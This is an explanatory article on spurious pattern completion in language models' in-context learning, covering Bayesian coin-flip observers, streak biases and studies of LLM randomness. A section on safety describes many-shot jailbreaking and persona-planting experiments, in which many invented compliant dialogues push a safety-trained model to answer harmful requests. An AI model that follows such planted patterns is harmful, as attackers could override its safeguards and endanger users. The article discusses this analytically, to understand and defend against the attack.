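# Spurious pattern completion in in-context learning and its security implications

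## How a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt

Spurious pattern completion is an error in which a language model continues or asserts a regularity more strongly than the evidence in its prompt supports. The prompt is the text that a user, or a program acting for one, gives the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily pick up regularities from their prompts, and this is much of what makes them useful. After seeing a few invoices turned into table rows, for example, a model will turn the next invoice into a row as well. But some regularities are accidental, and others are planted by an attacker. Researchers have studied the accidental ones mostly with random sequences of numbers or coin flips, and the attacks with prompts that contain up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly.

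### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer.

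A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Near zero, the most likely token is chosen almost every time, although Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero.

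Testers like low temperatures because the answers repeat, but some current models don't allow them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to AWS's page on the model. Anyone testing such a model has to submit the same prompt many times and report a rate, since a single answer is only one random sample.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

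When a language model makes its next prediction, it can take into account only the text in its context window, the maximum amount it can process at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A prompt for GPT-6 Astra can therefore hold nearly 500 times as much text as one for GPT-3, and correspondingly more examples.

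In-context learning means that a model adapts to examples or text in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs "the sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huitre" and "the window" with "la fenetre", and then gives "cheese" followed by a blank. The intended completion is "fromage". Nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation, so the model has to infer the task from the three pairs.

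Each worked example in a prompt is called a shot, and this prompt has three. Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for a prompt with an instruction and no examples, "one-shot" for a prompt with a single example, and "few-shot" for a prompt with as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3.

Three examples are never enough to determine a rule, so how a model interprets them depends heavily on what it learned in training. The three French nouns in the cheese prompt are all feminine, so they also fit a rule that allows only feminine nouns and would exclude "fromage", which is masculine. Hardly anybody would infer that rule, because people who know some French have seen many vocabulary lists and few lists of feminine nouns glossed in English. A model's training text presumably has a similar balance.

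Researchers disagree somewhat about how much in-context learning depends on tasks the model met in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it already knows. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, repeats this caution because practitioners often speak as if the model had learned something new. The answer matters for spurious completions because, if the examples mainly call up a task the model already knows, two or three of them could trigger a rule that they barely support. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning as "a form of pattern completion", which fits either view.

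Accounts also disagree on how large a model must be to learn in context. Brown and colleagues compared models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights) and reported mostly smooth growth in performance, with examples often helping the larger models more. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts the first appearance of in-context learning at around 100 billion parameters, which seems to imply too sharp a threshold.

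### Why training rewards the continuation of patterns

Models acquire this ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training. The model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The loss, a penalty for each prediction, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

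Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this objective is enough to produce in-context learning. They write the expected loss on a sequence of L tokens as a sum over positions:

loss = Σ E[ −log P(x_ℓ | x_1, …, x_(ℓ−1)) ], for ℓ = 1 to L

The minimum of each term is the uncertainty about token x_ℓ that would remain for a perfect predictor that had seen every earlier token. If the statistics of the text do not change with position, this minimum stays the same or falls as ℓ grows, because more context never makes a perfect predictor worse. Where the minimum falls, a model can get close to it only by using the earlier tokens. A model that predicts well therefore adapts to its prompt without being explicitly designed to.

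In one example, a body of text mixes passages from a Harry Potter book and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The token after "Mr." might be "Dursley" or "Wonka", and at the start of a passage a model can only split its probability between them. Once "Mr. Wonka" has occurred, the simplest policy is to predict "Wonka" after the next "Mr." as well. Attention components known as induction heads do this kind of copying by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

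The same policy can mislead. Riechers and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of coin flips, drawing a new coin for each sequence from a bag of coins with different biases, and then presented a fair coin. If the bag holds three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, an ideal predictor initially puts the chance of heads at 1/2. One head makes the 3/4 coin three times as likely as the 1/4 coin and raises the predicted chance of another head to 7/12. A second head raises it to 9/14. If the coin is the fair one, the expected loss rises after the first flip from 0.693 to about 0.707. It falls again once there are enough flips to show that the coin is nearly balanced. Riechers and colleagues describe the network as working through "some spurious correlations" on the way.

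This predictor's behaviour is correct by the standard of its training. Two of the three coins in the bag were biased, so leaning towards bias early improves its predictions on average and worsens them only for the fair coin. Patterns are probably common in ordinary text too. People seldom list numbers unless something connects them, and an assistant that has behaved one way twenty times in a conversation usually keeps doing so.

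Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers only sequences of the kind that the model saw in training, and that their experiments used synthetic data. The argument may well not apply to a prompt containing hundreds of fabricated conversations.

### Safety training and jailbreaks

After pretraining alone, a model will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of the behaviour they want and then, commonly, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank alternative outputs, and training makes the model favour outputs like the higher-ranked ones. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, by making a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request. The model still predicts the next token from everything in its context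 window, so the rest of the prompt can shift that prediction.

A jailbreak is a method of getting a model past its developer's safeguards. Some models now have safeguards besides safety training. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's page on an earlier model in the Fable series, lists safety classifiers that can decline requests, so an outside observer who sees a refusal cannot be sure whether it came from the model's training or from a filter.

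### Two cases

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models short lists of numbers, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, and asked them to describe the regularity in one sentence. When the numbers were random, most replies stated a rule that the numbers did not follow. Four of the five models did this far less when the prompt allowed "random" as an answer.

The other case is an attack in which the attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues where an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a safety-trained model still refuses after a handful of these dialogues but tends to answer after a very large number, up to 256 in the company's tests.

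These are different failures. The random numbers contain no rule, so the mistake is asserting one. The invented dialogues contain a real pattern, because the assistant complies every time, so the document probably continues with it complying again. But that prediction is a poor guide to how a safety-trained assistant should treat the last request, because the attacker wrote all the evidence. A planted pattern is a regularity that someone writes into a prompt so that the model will continue it.

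It is not settled whether the two failures share a cause. The effect of allowing "random" suggests that some of the invented rules come from the question, which presupposes that there is a rule to find. Ishikawa and colleagues also suspect a built-in pressure to supply an answer. The attack involves no such presupposition. The leading explanation for it is ordinary in-context learning, because performance on harmless tasks improves with added examples along curves of the same form. But similar curves can have different causes, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes the mechanism as unexplained.

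### Two ways to score an attack

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered under attack. The judge may be a person but is far more often another program. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the full study behind Anthropic's report, used a classifier that detects refusals. The rate depends on the judge, and it can miss large increases in small probabilities. If an attack raises the probability of a forbidden "yes" from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a tester who tries a hundred requests will most likely count zero successes both before and after.

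Negative log-likelihood picks up such changes. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a stated answer, the same quantity as the training penalty, and lower values mean that the answer is more likely. In the example it falls from 11.5 to 6.9. For a prompt with n shots, Anil and colleagues average it over many prompts:

NLL = E[ −log P(a* | q_1, a_1, …, q_n, a_n, q*) ]

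Here the q's and a's are the questions and answers in the examples, q* is the final request, and a* is the harmful answer whose probability the researchers measure. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so their penalties add up.

The measure tracks only one wording of the answer, so it can miss cases where a model complies in other words. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer grants. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison for that reason.

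### Streaks, and a dispute about basketball

Work on random sequences often refers to two beliefs about streaks from psychology. The hot-hand belief is that a streak of successes will continue. It is a fallacy only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that no outcome changes the chances of the next. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak in an independent random process is due to end. After five heads from a fair coin, someone who commits it thinks tails is more likely than heads on the sixth flip.

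The term "hot hand" comes from basketball, where players and fans believe that a shooter who has just scored is more likely to score again. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky found no sign of the effect in shooting records and called the belief an illusion, and most academics agreed for about three decades. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, then showed that the usual calculation is biased downward. In a finite sequence, the expected proportion of successes immediately after a streak is lower than the true probability of success. For three flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after a head is 5/12 rather than 1/2. With the bias corrected, the 1985 data gave significant evidence of streaks. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the correction but are more reserved about the result, because they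 trace the evidence to one of the twenty-six shooters and judge the available experiments too small to measure the effect well.

A researcher measuring how often a language model writes "heads" after three heads in a row is likely to compute the same proportion, often from short sequences. Without a correction, a model that extends streaks too often could look neutral, and a neutral model could appear to commit the gambler's fallacy.

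## Deciding when a completed pattern is a mistake

Whether a completion is spurious depends on what a good predictor would have done with the same prompt. Describing that predictor requires choosing a null model, a prior over rules, and an updating rule. The null model is the process that produces the data if there is no pattern, such as a fair coin. The prior gives each candidate pattern a probability before any data are seen. The updating rule, normally Bayes' rule, combines the prior with the data. When people disagree about whether a language model has made a mistake, they often disagree about one of these choices without having stated it.

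### Why simplicity has to enter

Data alone never determine which rule is right. Any five numbers fit some polynomial of degree four or lower, including the list 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 from the tests by Ishikawa and colleagues. The polynomial through those five gives −68 as the sixth number, a prediction few people would trust even though the polynomial fits the list perfectly.

Lists with an obvious pattern have the same problem. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper that proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, considers the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural continuation is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. The trick is easier to see when the formula is in another form:

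2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4)

The product is zero for the first four values of k, so it has no effect until the fifth. Replacing the 2 in front of it with another number c makes the fifth term 10 + 24c, which can equal any number, depending on c.

The usual reason for preferring 10 is Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that is consistent with the data. A prior can express the principle by giving shorter rules more probability. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior does this for computer programs. Every program p that outputs a string x adds to the probability of x, and long programs add less. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives one version as

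m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that output x

where |p| is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore counts for about a thousandth as much. The polynomial for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 does badly by this standard, since it needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers. A program that simply prints the list would be about as short, and it implies nothing about a sixth number.

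No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. In practice, a tester picks a few candidate rules and assigns their probabilities by hand, so any claim that a model overreacted to a pattern depends on the tester's judgement.

### An ideal observer for coin flips

An ideal observer is an imaginary predictor that applies Bayes' rule exactly to a stated prior. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a source always gives heads, and that otherwise it is a fair coin. Each head is certain under the first hypothesis and has probability one half under the second, so each head doubles the odds of "always heads":

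odds after n heads = (0.01 / 0.99) × 2ⁿ

If these odds give "always heads" a probability of q, the observer predicts another head with probability q + (1 − q)/2. After 5 heads, the odds are about 0.32, q is 0.24 and the prediction is 0.62. After 10 heads, the odds are about 10.3, q is 0.91 and the prediction is 0.96. A single tail rules out "always heads" and returns the prediction to 0.5.

This observer's prediction changes quite suddenly, although every head doubles the odds. Doubling the odds hardly affects a probability that is close to 0 or 1, so most of the change happens in between. Here q rises from 0.24 to 0.72 between the fifth head and the eighth. With a prior of one in a million, the same jump would come around the twentieth head. An abrupt change in a language model's output, such as the sharp transitions seen in GPT models, is therefore compatible with a steady accumulation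 of evidence.

The choice of prior matters a great deal. Another common one treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and after k heads in n flips it leads to a prediction of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The two priors give noticeably different answers for the same streaks:

| Heads in a row | Certainly a fair coin | 1% chance of "always heads" | Any bias equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
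| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A model that gives heads a probability of 0.86 after five heads is far too confident by the standard in the third column, but exactly right by the standard in the fourth.

A prediction can be far from a coin's true probability without being a mistake. A fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand attempts. After seeing this, an observer who started with a 1% prior that the source always produces heads will predict an eleventh head with probability 0.96. The true probability is 0.5, but the observer's prediction is reasonable because 91% of the sources that begin with ten heads always produce heads.

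### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a Bayesian observer of biased coins. They used open models with at most 8 billion parameters from the Gemma-2, Phi, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families. Some were base models, which have only been pretrained, and others were also trained to follow instructions. To study the effect of size, they used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

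Each prompt stopped just before the result of a flip, and the researchers averaged over 50 wordings. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the model and rescaled them to add up to one. They scored the model by total variation distance, which for a coin is the gap between the predicted and correct probabilities of heads.

Without any examples, every model leaned towards heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped the base models, which mostly kept heads at around 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the prompt put the chance of heads at 0% or 100%. Example flips helped much more. Three flips reduced the error considerably and longer sequences reduced it further, although some error remained after 100 flips. Larger models did no better, and the largest Pythia model mostly did worse than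 the smaller ones.

To look at the updating itself, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway. An observer who counts all flips equally is slow to register such a change, and the models were faster. The researchers reproduced this by shrinking the old counts before adding each new flip:

heads ← γ × heads + (1 if the flip is heads, otherwise 0)

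The count of tails follows the same rule, and the predicted probability of heads is the heads count divided by the sum of the two counts. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

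The lower values of γ somewhat weaken that conclusion. In a long sequence the total count approaches 1/(1 − γ), so the prediction is based on the equivalent of about 11 flips when γ is 0.91 but only 1.4 when it is 0.31. After a long, balanced run, one more head would move the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.54 when γ is 0.91 and to about 0.85 when it is 0.31. Discounting old flips makes sense for a coin that may change, as this one did, but a model that discounts them so heavily would predict that almost every short streak from a fair coin will continue.

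The finding that examples outweigh stated instructions also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence about a coin either as a written-out record of flips or as a statement of its rate of heads. They measured the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome, as Gupta and colleagues had, and separately asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the next-outcome probability followed a record of 64 flips with a slope of 0.74 and a stated rate with a slope of 0.01, where 1 would mean following it fully. The answers to the explicit question instead followed the statement and hardly moved with the record. A tester who used only one of these methods would be misled about which kind of evidence the model uses.

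### Evidence against Bayesian updating

One objection to the Bayesian reading requires no assumption about the prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian observer must have the martingale property, meaning that generating more data for itself cannot change its prediction on average. The observer with the 1% prior satisfies this. After five heads, it predicts a sixth with probability 0.622. If it then imagines the sixth flip, the result is heads with probability 0.622, which raises the next prediction to 0.696, or tails with probability 0.378, which lowers it to 0.5. The weighted average is still 0.622, because an imagined flip gives no new information about the coin.

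Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. They supplied 50 coin flips, let the model generate more, and compared the drift in its output with the drift a Bayesian observer would produce by chance. Most models passed at 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common at 100. The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucinations" because the model changes its predictions in response to data it generated itself. They also point out that a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up over a long run, so failures at 100 flips are weaker evidence than failures on short runs.

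Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that results like these rule out exact Bayesian inference, and ask how much the deviations worsen predictions. A fair flip takes one bit to predict. After 256 flips, two Qwen2.5 models needed on average only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction than a Bayesian reference, after a small adjustment that kept their probabilities away from zero. This is reassuring for predicting ordinary sequences, but less so for spurious completion, because a striking streak at the end of a balanced sequence is rare, and large errors there would hardly change the average.

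Some of the evidence concerns good and bad news. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Anthropic's Claude 1.2 choose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid either half a dollar or nothing. They explained its choices with a standard model from psychology, in which each payout r moves the expected value V of a machine by a fraction α of the surprise:

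V ← V + α(r − V)

The best fit had an α of 0.86 for payouts above expectation and 0.08 for those below. At an expected value of 25 cents, a win would raise the estimate to 46.5 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 23. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also showed an asymmetry. The asymmetry reversed for payouts from the machine Claude had not chosen, and it disappeared when the prompt attributed the plays to someone else.

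An observer who only wanted to estimate the payout rates would treat wins and losses alike, no matter who pulled the lever, but the task was to earn money. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks to maximise winnings in such games, a procedure known to produce nearly optimal strategies, and found the same asymmetries. They suggest that the pattern may be rational for this task. They also inferred the learning rates from choices, so another process could have produced the pattern. The result is better evidence that framing matters than that the updating is faulty.

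Order and length also cause problems in less artificial settings. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that in simulated trials, the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and that instructions to update in a Bayesian way did not remove order effects. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updating is roughly Bayesian but deteriorates over long interactions.

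Much of this changes when a model can reason in writing before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and gave models the prior and the exact probabilities of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. With reasoning, recent open models calculated them almost exactly in the simpler version of the task. In the harder version, which has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it could only reason, but came close to the correct probabilities once it could run code.

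Li and colleagues found something similar when they measured how many new coin flips it takes to offset an old record of 64 flips. An ideal observer would need 64. Across nine open models that answered directly, it took only 20 to 53 flips to offset the full record, and 9 to 151 to offset a summary of its counts. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts, and it took 58 to 67 flips to offset either form. A finding about whether a model is Bayesian therefore applies only to the way the tester let it answer.

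### Whether a reasonable guess can still be an error

Suppose a prompt describes a coin as fair and lists six heads in a row, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a seventh. The best argument for this prediction is that the model learned to predict documents, and writers seldom describe such a streak unless it matters, perhaps because the coin turns out to be rigged.

There is some theory behind this defence. Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor can learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference if its training data come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols as they go. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the result depends on specific assumptions and is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. (A rival account describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning,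 but that is a dispute about mechanism.)

The defence can excuse almost any single prediction, because some prior would make it reasonable. It is convincing only if the prior is fixed in advance, for example from how often such streaks appear in training text, or if the model passes tests that hold under every prior, such as the martingale test. Results on such tests are mixed so far.

The opposing argument is that the user has already supplied the null model. If the coin is fair and the flips are independent, the probability of heads is 0.5 after any streak. Writers' habits explain the model's answer but don't make it correct. Similarly, a model that reproduces a common arithmetic mistake may have predicted the text well, but its answer is still wrong.

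Which side is right depends mostly on whether the user is reporting that the coin is fair or stipulating it. A user who reports it may be mistaken. Allowing a 1% chance that the coin always lands heads gives exactly the predictions in the third column of the table, and after enough heads even a cautious observer should stop believing the report. If the user stipulates that the coin is fair, as a textbook exercise does, no number of heads should change the prediction.

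Current models do not reliably distinguish a probability they have been told to assume from one they should revise on new evidence. Li and colleagues told six of their models to assume a particular probability of heads, then showed them flips that pointed to a different one. None of the six revised the probability when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, but four did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. A fair test of spurious completion should therefore state that the null model is a stipulation and include more than one form of the question.

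### Lack of evidence and lack of authority

Unlike the coin examples, planted examples clearly contain a pattern. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 invented exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions as a character such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Post-training normally suppresses such characters. As the examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off near its maximum.

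This is the same curve as in the coin calculation, and Bigelow and colleagues explain it the same way. They add the evidence from the examples to the logarithm of the prior odds, except that each example counts for less than the one before. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data.

When the examples in a prompt show an assistant answering in character, it is reasonable to predict that the next answer will be in character too. Continuing the pattern is still a mistake, because whoever wrote the examples had no right to decide how the assistant behaves. This differs from the mistake of finding a rule in random numbers, where there is no evidence for the rule.

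A prompt's statistics cannot show whether the person who put a pattern there lacked the authority to do so. In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues used sentences from financial news as examples, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. Here too the model had to follow its examples against what it had learned in training, but doing so was the right response because a user is entitled to choose the labels for a classification task. Before scoring planted patterns, a tester has to decide who may set which rules. For instance, a user might be free to set the format of the answers but not to cancel the developer's safety policy.

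The two faults also need different remedies. When a model infers a rule from random data, more data should make the rule less plausible, and a model that is better at inference should reject it sooner. Neither remedy works for planted examples, because adding more of them strengthens the evidence for how the document continues, and better inference would only make the model more confident in that continuation. An answer that follows three planted dialogues has both faults, because three are weak evidence even of what comes next. With two hundred dialogues the evidence is strong, but they still have no authority over how the model should answer.

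## Testing models on random and short sequences

There are three main ways to test whether a language model detects patterns that are not there. A tester can show it data and read the probabilities it gives to the next token, ask it to produce a random sequence, or ask it to explain or judge data. These tests can give conflicting results even for a single model. When Llama 3 wrote out sequences of coin flips, about 65% of flips differed from the one before, so it seemed to avoid streaks. When the same researchers gave it four heads in a row, it put the probability of a fifth at 0.74, so it seemed to extend them.

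Both figures come from *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024), and they are compatible. Llama 3 hardly ever writes four heads in a row, so its own sequences contain almost no evidence of what it would write after such a run.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading next-token probabilities | How strongly the model expects each outcome after a history the tester chooses | What it would answer if asked, or after reasoning |
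| Generating a sequence | Whether its outcomes are balanced and independent | How it reacts to histories it rarely writes |
| Explaining or judging data | Whether it asserts a rule or connection that the data do not support | How far the question invited the assertion |

### Reading the next-token probabilities

Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models short runs of flips and recorded the probability of heads on the next one:

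| Flips so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Three tails | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Four heads | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Four tails | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 predicts the end of every streak with near certainty, which is an extreme form of the gambler's fallacy. Gemma 2's results in the table mostly reflect a bias against heads, since it gives heads a probability of 0.27 after four heads and 0.21 after four tails. The first figure alone would look like the gambler's fallacy. Subtracting the four-tails figure from the four-heads figure removes this kind of general bias. The difference is only 0.06 for Gemma 2 and 0.04 for GPT-3.5, but 0.20 for Llama 3 and 0.27 for Llama 3.1, which seem to extend streaks. The numbers are rough because the researchers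 could see only the five most likely tokens at each point and had to word the prompt differently for Gemma 2.

Preferences for particular answers can be very strong. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured them by asking for a random integer between 1 and N and calculating the probability of every possible reply:

P(n) = Σ [ Π P(v_i | prompt, v_1, …, v_(i−1)) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

The sum runs over the ways v of writing the number n, with and without a leading space, and the product runs over the tokens in each. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the final token. Without it, the "1" at the start of "17" would count as an answer of 1. This method has no sampling error, whereas asking the model a hundred times gives only a coarse estimate of the distribution over a hundred numbers.

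Ansari had usable results for 15 pairs of open models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In every pair, the tuned version's distribution was further from uniform. For numbers up to 30, about 13% of the probability in the base version of Gemma-3-4B would have to move to make the distribution uniform, compared with 97% in the tuned version. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned version chose 17 almost every time. Tuned models also almost never chose multiples of ten, while base models chose them about as often as uniform choice would. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, as is usual, made little difference, so the preferences come from the models rather than the sampling program.

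A model's bias toward a particular word is not spurious pattern completion when the prompt contains no data to misread. But a tester who uses only streaks of heads could easily mistake that bias for a response to the streak.

Reading probabilities also has practical problems. Reasoning models such as the Qwen3 family start by opening a block of reasoning, so the probability of a digit as the first token is almost zero, and Ansari had to switch the reasoning off. The position of the question also matters. Li and colleagues tried placing it at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. For two of their six locally run models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, neither position gave a next-flip probability that tracked a record of 64 flips well enough to use.

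The more basic limitation is that the model makes its prediction without writing out any working. In Li and colleagues' study, small models' explicit estimates hardly changed with a written record of coin flips, but once Qwen3-8B had written out a count of the heads, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.96. A tester who reads probabilities, as Gupta and colleagues did, therefore measures the model's immediate prediction, which may differ a lot from the answer a user would get.

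### Asking for random sequences: the early GPT models

Much of the later work on generated sequences follows *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), in which Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues tested OpenAI's models two years before Bigelow's work on planted characters. They asked each model to simulate a weighted coin with a stated probability of tails. For each of 13 probabilities, they collected 200 sequences and kept the first 50 flips of each.

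Two early models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were heavily biased whatever the stated probability. Their successor text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, produced sequences that looked random and roughly matched the stated probability. The versions of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT also did this when tails was the less likely side, but otherwise they mostly ended up repeating "tails". GPT-4 followed the stated probability closely, but its sequences were too similar to one another. When the researchers asked for exactly 50%, the newer models mostly alternated strictly between heads and tails, which they did not do at 49% or 51%.

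The sequences also had too few long runs, as human attempts at randomness do. Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce this with a simple rule that compensates for the recent past:

P(tails) = 2p − (share of tails in the last 5 flips), limited to between 0 and 1

Here p is the probability that the prompt specified. With p at 0.5 and four tails in the last five flips, the rule gives a 0.2 probability that the next flip is tails. However, GPT-3.5 repeated some sequences of around 20 flips more often than the rule predicts.

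In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and told it that the samples might come from a fair coin or a non-random algorithm. When the prompt contained only a few flips, a version of GPT-3.5 continued with random-looking output. As the prompt grew longer, the model switched rather suddenly to repeating the pattern and became almost certain of the right continuation. When the researchers asked whether such sequences were random, GPT-3.5's answer changed just as abruptly as the sequences grew longer, for each of nine patterns.

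The pattern was real, so repeating it was the right response and the jump is not in itself an error. Bigelow and colleagues argue that the jump shows a model choosing one hypothesis at a time rather than weighing several. That seems too strong, because the ideal observer of coin flips weighed two hypotheses and still changed its prediction quite suddenly. The main experiments can no longer be repeated exactly, because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003 by January 2024. However, Bigelow and colleagues found similar random-looking output in open models with more than 50 billion parameters.

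### Alternation and the wording of the request

Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 to flip 20 coins, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Their main measure was how often neighbouring flips differ. For a fair coin, this alternation rate averages one half at any sequence length, so it avoids the streak selection bias that affects success rates after streaks.

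Eight flips of a fair coin switch between heads and tails 3.5 times on average, which is 50% of the possible switches. Most of the models averaged about five switches (71%), even at higher temperatures, while people switch about 60% of the time. More than 94% of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of human ones. The models' sequences were also easier to predict. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the eighth flip from the previous seven. For a fair coin, its mean squared error is 0.25. The best achievable error is slightly above 0.24 on human sequences, and it was clearly lower on most of the models' sequences, though not on those GPT-3.5 generated at high temperatures.

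The models exaggerate a human bias, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on whether the flips are separated. When the flips had spaces between them, the alternation rate was 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.65 for both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. When the researchers asked for a single string without separators, the rate fell to 0.60 for GPT-4 and to 0.38 for the two Llama models, which repeated outcomes too often. Without spaces, a model can write several flips as one token, which may partly explain the difference. But when the researchers stopped Llama 3.1 from using such tokens in spaced sequences, its rate did not change significantly.

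The subject of the request mattered less. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tried eight descriptions of the same random process, including odd and even dice rolls, a random walk and a binary string. All six models alternated too often with all eight. The alternation rate was highest, reaching 0.80 for Llama 3.1, when the prompt asked for a random assignment of patients to treatment or control. They conclude that the bias is general and not specific to coins. This may not hold for other formats, because all eight prompts asked for results separated by spaces, the format in which the Llama models alternate too much.

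### Whether the models copy coin flips they have seen

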